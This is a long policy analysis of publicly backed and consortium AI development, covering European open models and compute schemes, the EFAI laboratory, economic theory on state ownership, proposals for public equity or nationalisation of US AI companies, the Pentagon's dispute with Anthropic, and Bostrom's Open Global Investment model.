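Apertus, the Swiss model, came out in September 2025. It belongs to a national programme that started with about 20 million Swiss francs and 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use. The team trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to crawl them. On the team's own general tests, the larger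 version scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was 13 months older.

As a rule of thumb, the compute in each model's main training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text.

| Model | Main support | Training compute, in calculations | What outsiders can get | Gap to the leading models at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
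| BLOOM | Volunteers and French public compute | 4 × 10²³ | Weights, code and much of the data, with limits on use | More than 2 years |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 and its donors | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data, code and intermediate versions | More than 8 months |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and public compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code and a full account of the data | More than 13 months |

The gaps in the table understate how far OLMo and Apertus were behind the frontier, because GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were not the best models of their time.

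### Newer consortia

Several European groups have built or promised open models since. EuroLLM-22B has 22 billion parameters and is free to download. Its makers trained it on EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, plans a family of models. Charles University in Prague coordinates the group with Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chip maker AMD, according to LUMI's *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*. The plan covers 35 languages, ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* reports.

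In June 2026 the European Commission chose another group, EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission had asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, which it calls "a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems" in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). EUROPA's prize includes up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*.

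That is a big step up from an earlier EU competition. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge* reports that each of the four winners received €250,000 and two million hours of computing for a model of at least 30 billion parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor target. BLOOM had as many as GPT-3 but performed worse, and many recent models use only a small part of their network for each token, so their total size is a poor measure of how much computing went into them. EUROPA could meet the Commission's requirement and still be a year or more behind the frontier.

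The AI Alliance, a non-profit group that IBM and Meta founded, is using Project Tapestry to find out whether institutions around the world can build a frontier model together without one company controlling the result. About 30 people met in Paris in May to plan the project, according to *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. They came from organisations including the Apertus team, India's BharatGen, AI Singapore and a university in Abu Dhabi. Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist and critic of closed laboratories, is the project's chief science adviser.

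Tapestry has published a planning report but no model. Its hardest technical problem is moving data between chips on different continents during a training run. The partners could reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while before it shares an update. They would still have to agree on the training data and the model design while working under different national laws.

### Public compute schemes

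Governments have put more effort into supplying compute than into building models. In 2023 a US government task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power, data and software. Congress did not provide the money, so the National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and companies. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot divides its resources among hundreds of projects, so none of them gets nearly enough to train a frontier model.

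The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science by linking AI to the data and supercomputers of America's national laboratories. It also depends on companies. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to it, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026). That is more than the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research in 2021. The scheme may produce new drugs or materials, but it doesn't create a public alternative to the companies, because scientists spend the credits on the companies' own products.

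The EU wants more AI computing power within its borders. On 30 July 2026 it invited firms to bid for seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add another €20 billion (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*).

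Even the full €30 billion, about €4.3 billion per site, may be too little. At the 2024 prices in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a public competitor, 100,000 chips with their connections, buildings and power equipment would cost about €6 billion. Those prices may have fallen since, but the chips that count as "advanced" in 2028 will be newer and possibly more expensive.

### The European Future AI Initiative

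The closest thing so far to the public laboratories that think tanks have proposed is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes an open, non-profit research laboratory with three kinds of support:

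- More than €1 billion to start with.
- Of that, €800 million over five years from private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl.
- Access to public supercomputers, which the member countries are "planning" to provide, for 100 million GPU-hours a year over five years.

The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that the laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

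EFAI will take the form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which lets several EU countries run a digital project together without a new treaty. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy already share an EDIC for open software and other digital tools (*Digital Commons EDIC launches to advance Europe’s technological sovereignty*). The Commission still has to approve the EDIC for EFAI and has promised to do so quickly.

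EFAI has already been slow by the standards of AI. It looks like a new name for the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. According to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026), that project had the backing of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March 2026. If the two are the same, the launch came about eight months late, and work will begin roughly a year and a half after the first announcement.

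EFAI's founders say it is for projects that are "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and need too much computing power and engineering for academic laboratories. This is a good reason to create a new institution, because universities' cost advantage in early research, described in the Aghion model, shrinks when each experiment needs expensive compute. An idea that is ten years from a product and needs thousands of chips to test therefore suits neither a university nor a company, but EFAI could take it on.

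### Why it looks beyond large language models

The announcement promises to go "Beyond Large Language Models". It doesn't list research topics, but the earlier plan did. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* names four early priorities:

- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards
- agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves
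- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines
- world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions

One practical reason for this choice is that a laboratory with about €200 million a year can't outspend the leading companies on language models, but it might find something they have overlooked. The companies' experience and large datasets would also be less useful in a new field. The EU is already paying for language models through EUROPA, so EFAI would add little by building another.

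The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar argument in *Frontier AI initiative*, its analysis of the earlier plan. It expects a non-profit to try approaches that companies have less reason to explore, because a non-profit doesn't face the same pressure to release products. The Centre wants the laboratory to focus on AI that people can understand and control.

But only part of the list is neglected. The leading companies already use reinforcement learning heavily and sell agents, so EFAI would compete with them on two of the four topics. World models and robotics are less crowded, although large companies work on those too.

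EFAI's openness also conflicts somewhat with its other aim, European technological sovereignty. If its researchers publish a better way to build AI, Google or Moonshot can use it to train a much larger version within months. The world would benefit, including European users, but Europe would still depend on foreign models. EFAI hopes its discoveries will lead to European start-ups, which would have a short head start and need a lot of capital to use it. The earlier plan was to hand projects over once private investors were willing to fund them. That follows the order Aghion and colleagues recommend, but they also warn that a company may want to take over too early.

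### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

Using 100 million GPU-hours a year means running about 11,400 chips continuously, slightly more than the Swiss supercomputer Alps has. At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, the access is worth €200 million a year, about as much as EFAI's cash.

EFAI's share of Europe's public machines is small compared with company machines. xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, 17 times as many as EFAI's computing hours represent. If company machines have kept growing at their earlier pace, the leader would now be between five and six times as powerful as Colossus was then, and EFAI's share would be about 1% of it. One planned gigafactory would have almost nine times as many chips as EFAI's hours represent.

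The Centre for Future Generations' €31.5 billion plan called for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each contains two GPUs, so the right comparison is with 400,000 chips. The type of chip also matters, because newer ones do several times as much work per hour. The table assumes that all of EFAI's hours are on one type of chip, running at 35% of its top speed, which is typical of large training runs. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.

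| Chip | Top speed, in trillions of calculations a second | EFAI's compute as a share of the 200,000 superchips | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | Training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 0.4% | 13 years | 7 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 1.1% | 4 years | 21 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as in the GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 2.9% | 19 months | 54 |

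The real mix will probably start near the first two rows. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses chips of the A100 generation, and Germany's JUPITER uses the H100 generation. Finland's LUMI-AI will have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, but it won't arrive until the second half of 2027 (Hart, 2026, *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). It is also harder to use all the hours on older machines at once, because the machines are in different countries and other scientists need them too.

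So EFAI can't train a model like Grok 4, which is already well over a year old, without giving up most of its other work for years. But it could train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5's main training run every few weeks. Moonshot certainly used more than that in total, because developers also spend a lot of compute on experiments beforehand and further training afterward. Even so, EFAI will have enough compute to build good models somewhat behind the frontier, and plenty to test new ideas at a useful size.

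### Is the problem money, purpose or organisation?

Lack of money explains why no consortium has led the frontier. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in six months, while the whole French contribution to BLOOM was worth about €3 million. CFG cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and says that the cost of developing them rises 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a frontier model would cost about 12 times as much in 2029 as in 2027, while EFAI has about €1 billion for five years.

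Money explains much less of the gap between consortia and the companies just behind the frontier. By the rule of thumb, Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out five months later and scored about as well as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, while Apertus scored about the same as a Meta model from 2024. More compute in the main training run would not have closed that gap by itself.

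Part of the difference is purpose. The Apertus team gave up data whose owners didn't want it used, and spent a lot of its training on languages that hardly affect the usual benchmarks. OLMo 2 32B, without that breadth of languages, scored about the same on the Apertus team's general tests with less than a fifth of the compute. Kimi writes better software, but that doesn't make Apertus a failure, and a Romansh speaker might reasonably prefer Apertus.

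Moonshot also had advantages that a public consortium could acquire. It had built several earlier models, and it gave Kimi a more efficient design and much more training in reasoning and tool use. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi on American models' answers, which a public laboratory might not be willing to do. Some of this advantage depends on money, since experiments and experienced staff are expensive, but much of it comes from having one team that builds a model, finds out what went wrong and tries again.

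Many consortia are badly set up for that. BigScience broke up when its model was finished, while Ai2, with permanent staff, released three generations of OLMo in under two years. EU research grants have a related problem, because applicants must describe their work years in advance. A critic quoted in Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* complained that applicants can't later change course because "the field has moved so much". The EU's research commissioner has said she wants to let scientists change direction during a project. CFG warns against governing a laboratory by consensus, which it blames for trouble in earlier European ventures.

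Ai2's models are also well behind, so good organisation isn't enough either. Germany has a €125 million programme to create new frontier laboratories instead of joining existing institutions together, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). If one of these laboratories does better than the large consortia with less money, that would be good evidence that poor organisation has been holding Europe back.

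EFAI could avoid some of these problems because it will have its own staff and five years of funding. But the Centre for Future Generations estimates a cost of €500,000 per person, so €200 million a year would pay for 400 people and nothing else. Seven governments will also each want some benefit at home.

Consortia have produced benefits that are easy to overlook. Researchers can study how OLMo learned because they have its data and its intermediate versions. Speakers of less common languages have models that no company would have built for them. Hundreds of researchers have also helped train a large model, which few could have done at their own universities. Many will take jobs at companies, so consortia are partly training staff for the firms they are meant to counterbalance, but governments and universities also gain a few more people who know how such models work.

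### What the private partners want

Private partners put up most of EFAI's initial money, and the two partners named in the announcement could earn some of it back. AMD competes with Nvidia, whose lead depends partly on how much software researchers have written for its chips. If EFAI's scientists write open software that works well on AMD's chips, AMD can sell more of them everywhere. AMD is already supplying the €387.8 million LUMI-AI and helps lead OpenEuroLLM through Silo AI. Schwarz Digits is bidding to build gigafactories, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*, and a laboratory that needs a lot of compute would be a useful customer.

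The partners can have these interests and still be sincere in their support, and some of the interests fit the public interest quite well. Europe would benefit if researchers depended less on a single chip maker. But AMD would have little reason to welcome a discovery that made large numbers of chips unnecessary, though a laboratory looking beyond today's methods should hope for one.

Donated credits are hard to value because the donor sets their price. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If its credits for the Genesis Mission have similar costs, $100 million of them would cost it about $15 million, unless it had to turn away paying customers to honour them. In return, thousands of scientists would get used to its models. The EU's RAISE scheme, which collects gifts of compute, models and data for scientists, asks donors to show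 support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to sign up. The condition is sensible but hard to check, because a gift to science can look the same as a free trial for several years.

EFAI's member countries could protect its independence by keeping its partners out of decisions about research topics and purchases, and by publishing its contracts with them. That independence will be tested when scientists ask to move a project because it would run faster on Nvidia's chips, or more cheaply in a data centre owned by a rival of Schwarz Digits.

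## State ownership and a single national project

A government could avoid depending on corporate partners by owning a frontier developer. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is a standard economic analysis of when public ownership is worthwhile. It argues that if a government could put everything it wanted into a contract, it would get the same result from a private operator as from its own staff. But no contract covers everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

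Their main example is prisons. A private operator can hire fewer or cheaper guards without asking anyone. Violence may rise, but the operator keeps the savings. A public warden needs the government's permission to make the same cut, and the government can refuse if the harm is too great.

### When private owners cut too much

In the model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The cost cuts save c(e) but reduce quality by b(e), while the improvements are worth β(i). Each party tries to maximise a different sum:

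- Society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i
- A private operator: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i
- A public manager: ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

A private operator ignores b(e), the quality lost through cost cutting, so it cuts costs too much. It also improves quality too little, because it must bargain with the government over the price of each improvement and gets only half the value. A public manager takes the lost quality into account but gets a smaller share of most gains, because the government could replace the manager and lose only a fraction λ of the gain. When λ is small, the manager is easy to replace and has little reason to try anything new.

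Suppose effort costing x million dollars produces savings or quality improvements worth 4√x million dollars. The table shows the net gain over a basic service, in millions of dollars.

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Private operator | Public manager, partly replaceable (λ = 0.5) | Public manager, irreplaceable (λ = 1) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
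| 50 cents | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 75 cents | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

In this example, public ownership with a partly replaceable manager does better once each dollar saved lowers the value of quality by about 63 cents. If the manager is irreplaceable, the threshold falls to 33 cents.

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves. This assumption may be wrong for frontier AI, where skipping a safety test could save $10 million and lead to billions in damage. An owner who bore none of the damage would still skip the test.

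### What this implies for frontier AI

The best economic argument for public ownership of frontier AI is that a profit-seeking owner has a reason to do the minimum where a contract is incomplete. Governments buy only a small part of what frontier companies sell, but Hart and colleagues point out that a regulation is also an incomplete contract. It can require a safety test, but it can't specify how hard the testers should look for deception or what to do about a danger nobody foresaw.

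The argument for state ownership is much weaker for ordinary uses such as coding, where customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. But a model that is good at coding may also endanger people who never bought it, so a government can't easily own the dangerous part and leave the rest to the market.

Public staff would also have less reason to develop new ideas, including better safety methods. Few people can lead a frontier training run, so in the model their λ would be close to 1 and they could demand a substantial share of what their ideas were worth. Civil service pay rules would probably prevent the government from paying them that much, and they could leave for a company.

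The analysis so far assumes that officials want what is best for the public, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who don't. A politician who takes bribes privatises too much, because a company will pay for a profitable contract, while a future public manager with no job security has little reason to pay. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs keeps too much in public hands. AI laboratories employ few people relative to their value, so bribery is probably the greater risk, which slightly favours public ownership. But the analysis leaves out officials who want the product itself, and an AI system that can spy, hack or plan military operations is much more useful to an ambitious government than a prison is.

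### Four kinds of state involvement

| Form | What the government gains | Who decides what to build | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive equity stake | A share of the profits | The company | The US government's 10% of the chip maker Intel |
| Contracts and security law | Access, and power to restrict sales | The company, within the government's limits | Lockheed Martin |
| Nationalisation | Ownership and control | Officials, or managers they appoint | Électricité de France |
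| Single merged project | Control of the only permitted developer | The project's leaders, under the government | The Manhattan Project |

A government can have a lot of control over a company without owning any of it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists the powers the US government has over private arms makers. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, controls their exports, places its own staff in their factories and can order them to put its contracts first.

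Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much compute that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. That would create a single project without formally nationalising any company, though experts dispute whether the act allows it.

A government could nationalise AI without merging the laboratories, by owning several and letting them compete. France both nationalised and merged its electricity industry after the Second World War. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* describes the industry before that as about 200 generating companies, 100 transport firms and 1,150 distributors, including two in Lyon that sold different kinds of current. Hajdari finds the logic behind the change "strikingly similar" to today's arguments about AI. The similarity is weaker on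 merging, because electricity customers gain from a single network, while people can use Claude and Gemini side by side.

### The 2026 proposals for public equity

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of the country's largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares. The details come from his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*:

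- A fund would hold the shares, worth an estimated $7 trillion.
- Seven commissioners would vote the shares in the public interest. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
- Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.
- An annual dividend of 5% could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

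In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth. This is a reasonable argument for compensation, but it applies equally to people in other countries whose writing trained the models, and the bill would pay only Americans.

The dividend could also undermine the bill's other aim, control. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion each year would take $350 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter, so the money would have to come from more profitable companies or from selling shares. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 25% in about 14 years. At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares would carry only about a quarter of the general votes unless the law also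 overrode the founders' special share.

Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders that month. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. By July he was suggesting that each leading company give 5% to a public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). President Trump also liked the general idea and spoke of "a partnership with the American public".

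These positions differ on control. Sanders wants enough votes to block decisions, while a 5% stake would give the public some of the profits and leave the companies' managers in charge. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a public shareholder as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, a 5% stake might be a low price for that protection.

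Government stakes also have defenders outside the industry. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes. The case is stronger for a fund with published rules than for stakes a president negotiates one company at a time, because a president can use private negotiations to reward friends.

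### A regulator that owns shares

*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute think tank, makes the free-market objection that Washington would be regulator, customer, subsidiser and shareholder at once, and that sharing in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction". "Inevitably" is too strong, because public pension funds hold shares in thousands of companies without running them. Sanders would regard public direction as the purpose of his bill.

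A government that owns shares in an AI company might become reluctant to enforce safety rules against it. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, considers a 5% public stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If a regulator delayed a model for six months and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. If the public owned half the company, it would lose $42.6 billion. The managers of the fund holding the shares would have a duty to point out these losses.

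The delay would cost public and private shareholders the same amount, and a good regulator should already count that loss. Public ownership mainly makes the loss more visible to officials. The fall in the fund's value would appear in its accounts almost immediately, but no accounts would record a disaster that the delay prevented.

The government already has a similar conflict of interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, a larger claim on the companies' future profits than Altman's 5%. So a small stake would probably make the conflict only a little worse. A 50% stake would make it much worse, particularly if every voter received a yearly payment that shrank when regulators held back a model. Non-voting shares in a fund with no role in safety decisions would reduce the conflict, but they would remove the public control that Sanders wants.

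The government could pay for a public dividend by taxing AI companies instead of holding their shares. According to scenarica, Anthropic proposed this and declined to discuss equity. Sanders, however, quotes an earlier Anthropic proposal for national funds "with stakes in A.I." A tax on profits would still give the government a reason to want large profits, but it wouldn't create a fund whose managers had to defend the share price.

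### Buying companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them and they become cheap. The companies' research and product teams would become national laboratories under congressional oversight, and their data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity suppliers. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff would earn civil service salaries.

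The plan has an advantage over the senator's. Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay a price based on hopes of huge profits, and a laboratory that no longer had to impress investors could stop doing competitive training runs that do little for users. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress already oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development, little of which goes to frontier AI.

But the company's main asset would be its staff, and the government would be buying it when they were most likely to leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, even though the company was thriving. Covering OpenAI's adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate would also cost about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of that research budget, unless the new laboratory did much less training.

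Schneier and Sanders expect the companies to struggle partly because rivals give away models only a few months behind. If they are right, the public could use those models without rescuing any company. The best reason to buy a failed laboratory would then be to keep its safety researchers together and protect its most dangerous models from theft. That would require a smaller organisation than the one they describe.

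The plan also looks weaker than when it was published in August, because Anthropic's record listing three months later made the company's failure seem less likely.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Public ownership serves the public only if the government's aims match the public interest. A government can want fewer restrictions than a company does, as the US Department of Defense showed in 2026.

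Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons.

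When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and blocked the two wider bans. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic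 said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

The Pentagon's position is defensible. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide which lawful weapons the army uses. But laws on surveillance and weapons predate these models, so they may permit uses that a legislature would forbid if it had considered them.

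Anthropic could refuse because it owned the model and could survive without the contract, which was worth about 1% of one quarter's revenue. It could also defend its refusal in court, where the public heard both sides. In a state laboratory, the same disagreement would probably have been internal. A manager who refused could lose their job, and the public might never learn that anyone had objected.

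### The reported request to pause research

The government can also want more caution than the companies do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked frontier companies to pause work that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal that work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

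VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the government doesn't need to own a company to stop a release. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks the handling of the encryption problem was sensible.

It may well have been, but outsiders can't check whether the agency wanted to protect the public, preserve its own ability to spy, or both. A company can at least decline a request or disclose it, whereas a state laboratory would receive an order, quite possibly a classified one.

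In both disputes, the government put its view of national security ahead of other goals. It therefore demanded fewer limits on its own use of AI and, if the reports are accurate, tighter limits on research that threatened its secrets. A state laboratory might likewise guard closely against theft but do much less to limit the use of AI for surveillance.

### One national project or several developers

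A merged project would go further than nationalising one company, because the government would also absorb or close the others. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the recommendation and examines how to make such a project safer, without saying whether it is a good idea.

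Supporters expect less racing because a single project would have no American rival. But it would still have foreign rivals, and the Commission used the words "racing to" AGI in its own recommendation. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to stay free to give up on AGI if they find they can't reach it safely.

Security is the other main attraction. RAND has found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models' weights. A single project would also leave fewer targets. If three laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%, compared with 10% for a merged project with the same risk as each laboratory. But the merged project would be a more valuable target, and a single theft could reveal everyone's best work.

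Governments can provide much of this protection by vetting staff and sharing intelligence with several companies, without merging them. Security is therefore a better argument for government help than for a single project.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power in very few people. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and much military work. Leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If a sufficiently capable and obedient AI did this work, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight, since even Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about it until he became president.

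Having several developers also provides a check on quality. If one company claims that its model is safe, researchers elsewhere can look for faults in similar models, and customers can switch to a competitor. Staff who think their employer is reckless can also move to a competitor. In a single project, a mistaken belief about safety could go unchallenged because everyone who knew enough to question it would work for the same organisation.

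### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes replacing some of these outside checks with internal ones. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or stop major steps, such as training a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a team with no role in managing the risks would estimate their size.

Staff would have to report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In that system's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

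Employees who disagreed about safety could use a formal channel in which a representative would argue their case and keep them anonymous. Whistleblower law would also protect them. They would clearly be better off than the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, and a legislature could require the same channel at private companies.

These safeguards would protect much better against honest mistakes than against a president who wanted to misuse the project. The president commands the agencies involved and could press for allies to be appointed to the board. Congress could cut off funding, but that would work only if the project kept Congress informed and the president complied.

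### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes Open Global Investment (OGI), a model that keeps AI development in companies but spreads their ownership around the world. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The model allows for one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which would be better.

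In one illustrative version, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, but only founders and citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI can get shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. No country may own more than, say, 20%. The company would keep data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Its American machines might shut down unless enough other governments kept sending them coded approval.

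Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally.

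The comparison reverses if we count the people needed for a majority. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably at least that share of its stocks, so about 1% of humanity could outvote everyone else under OGI. If Americans controlled a national project equally, a majority of them would be about 2.1% of humanity. Both figures are tiny, and the second assumes that American democracy would control the project, which Bostrom rightly doubts. OGI spreads influence across more countries, but it's hard to call it more democratic.

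How much racing would continue depends on the number of companies. Several companies would keep competing much as they do now. To leave only one, the host government would have to suppress or merge the others, which would bring back most of the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom hopes foreign investors would feel less need to build a rival AI, but he accepts that shares alone wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to stop.

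Under OGI, data centres in several countries make it harder for the US government to take over the company, but they also give spies more places to attack. A merged national project could keep its best model at one guarded site.

OGI has stronger outside checks than a national project because the company and the government could each obstruct the other, and a listed company has to disclose a lot, as Anthropic did in its S-1. But wide ownership can still leave control with a few people, as at Anthropic, where public investors can't outvote the founders.

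The model does less to address the problem that Hart and colleagues identified. Private owners would still decide whatever the rules left open, and would gain from cutting costs at other people's expense. Bostrom leaves most of these problems to regulation. He also wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company. As shareholders, they would also have a reason to oppose costly safety rules, which is the same conflict of interest as in Altman's 5% plan, but on a worldwide scale.

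Bostrom's main argument for OGI is that it could start soon. It uses existing company law, needs little public money and gives today's companies less reason to resist than nationalisation would. But it also depends on a promise that governments will respect the company's independence. A foreign fund deciding whether to buy shares would have to judge how far to trust an American promise. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives the fund some reason for doubt, though the August ruling shows that a company can sometimes defend itself in court.
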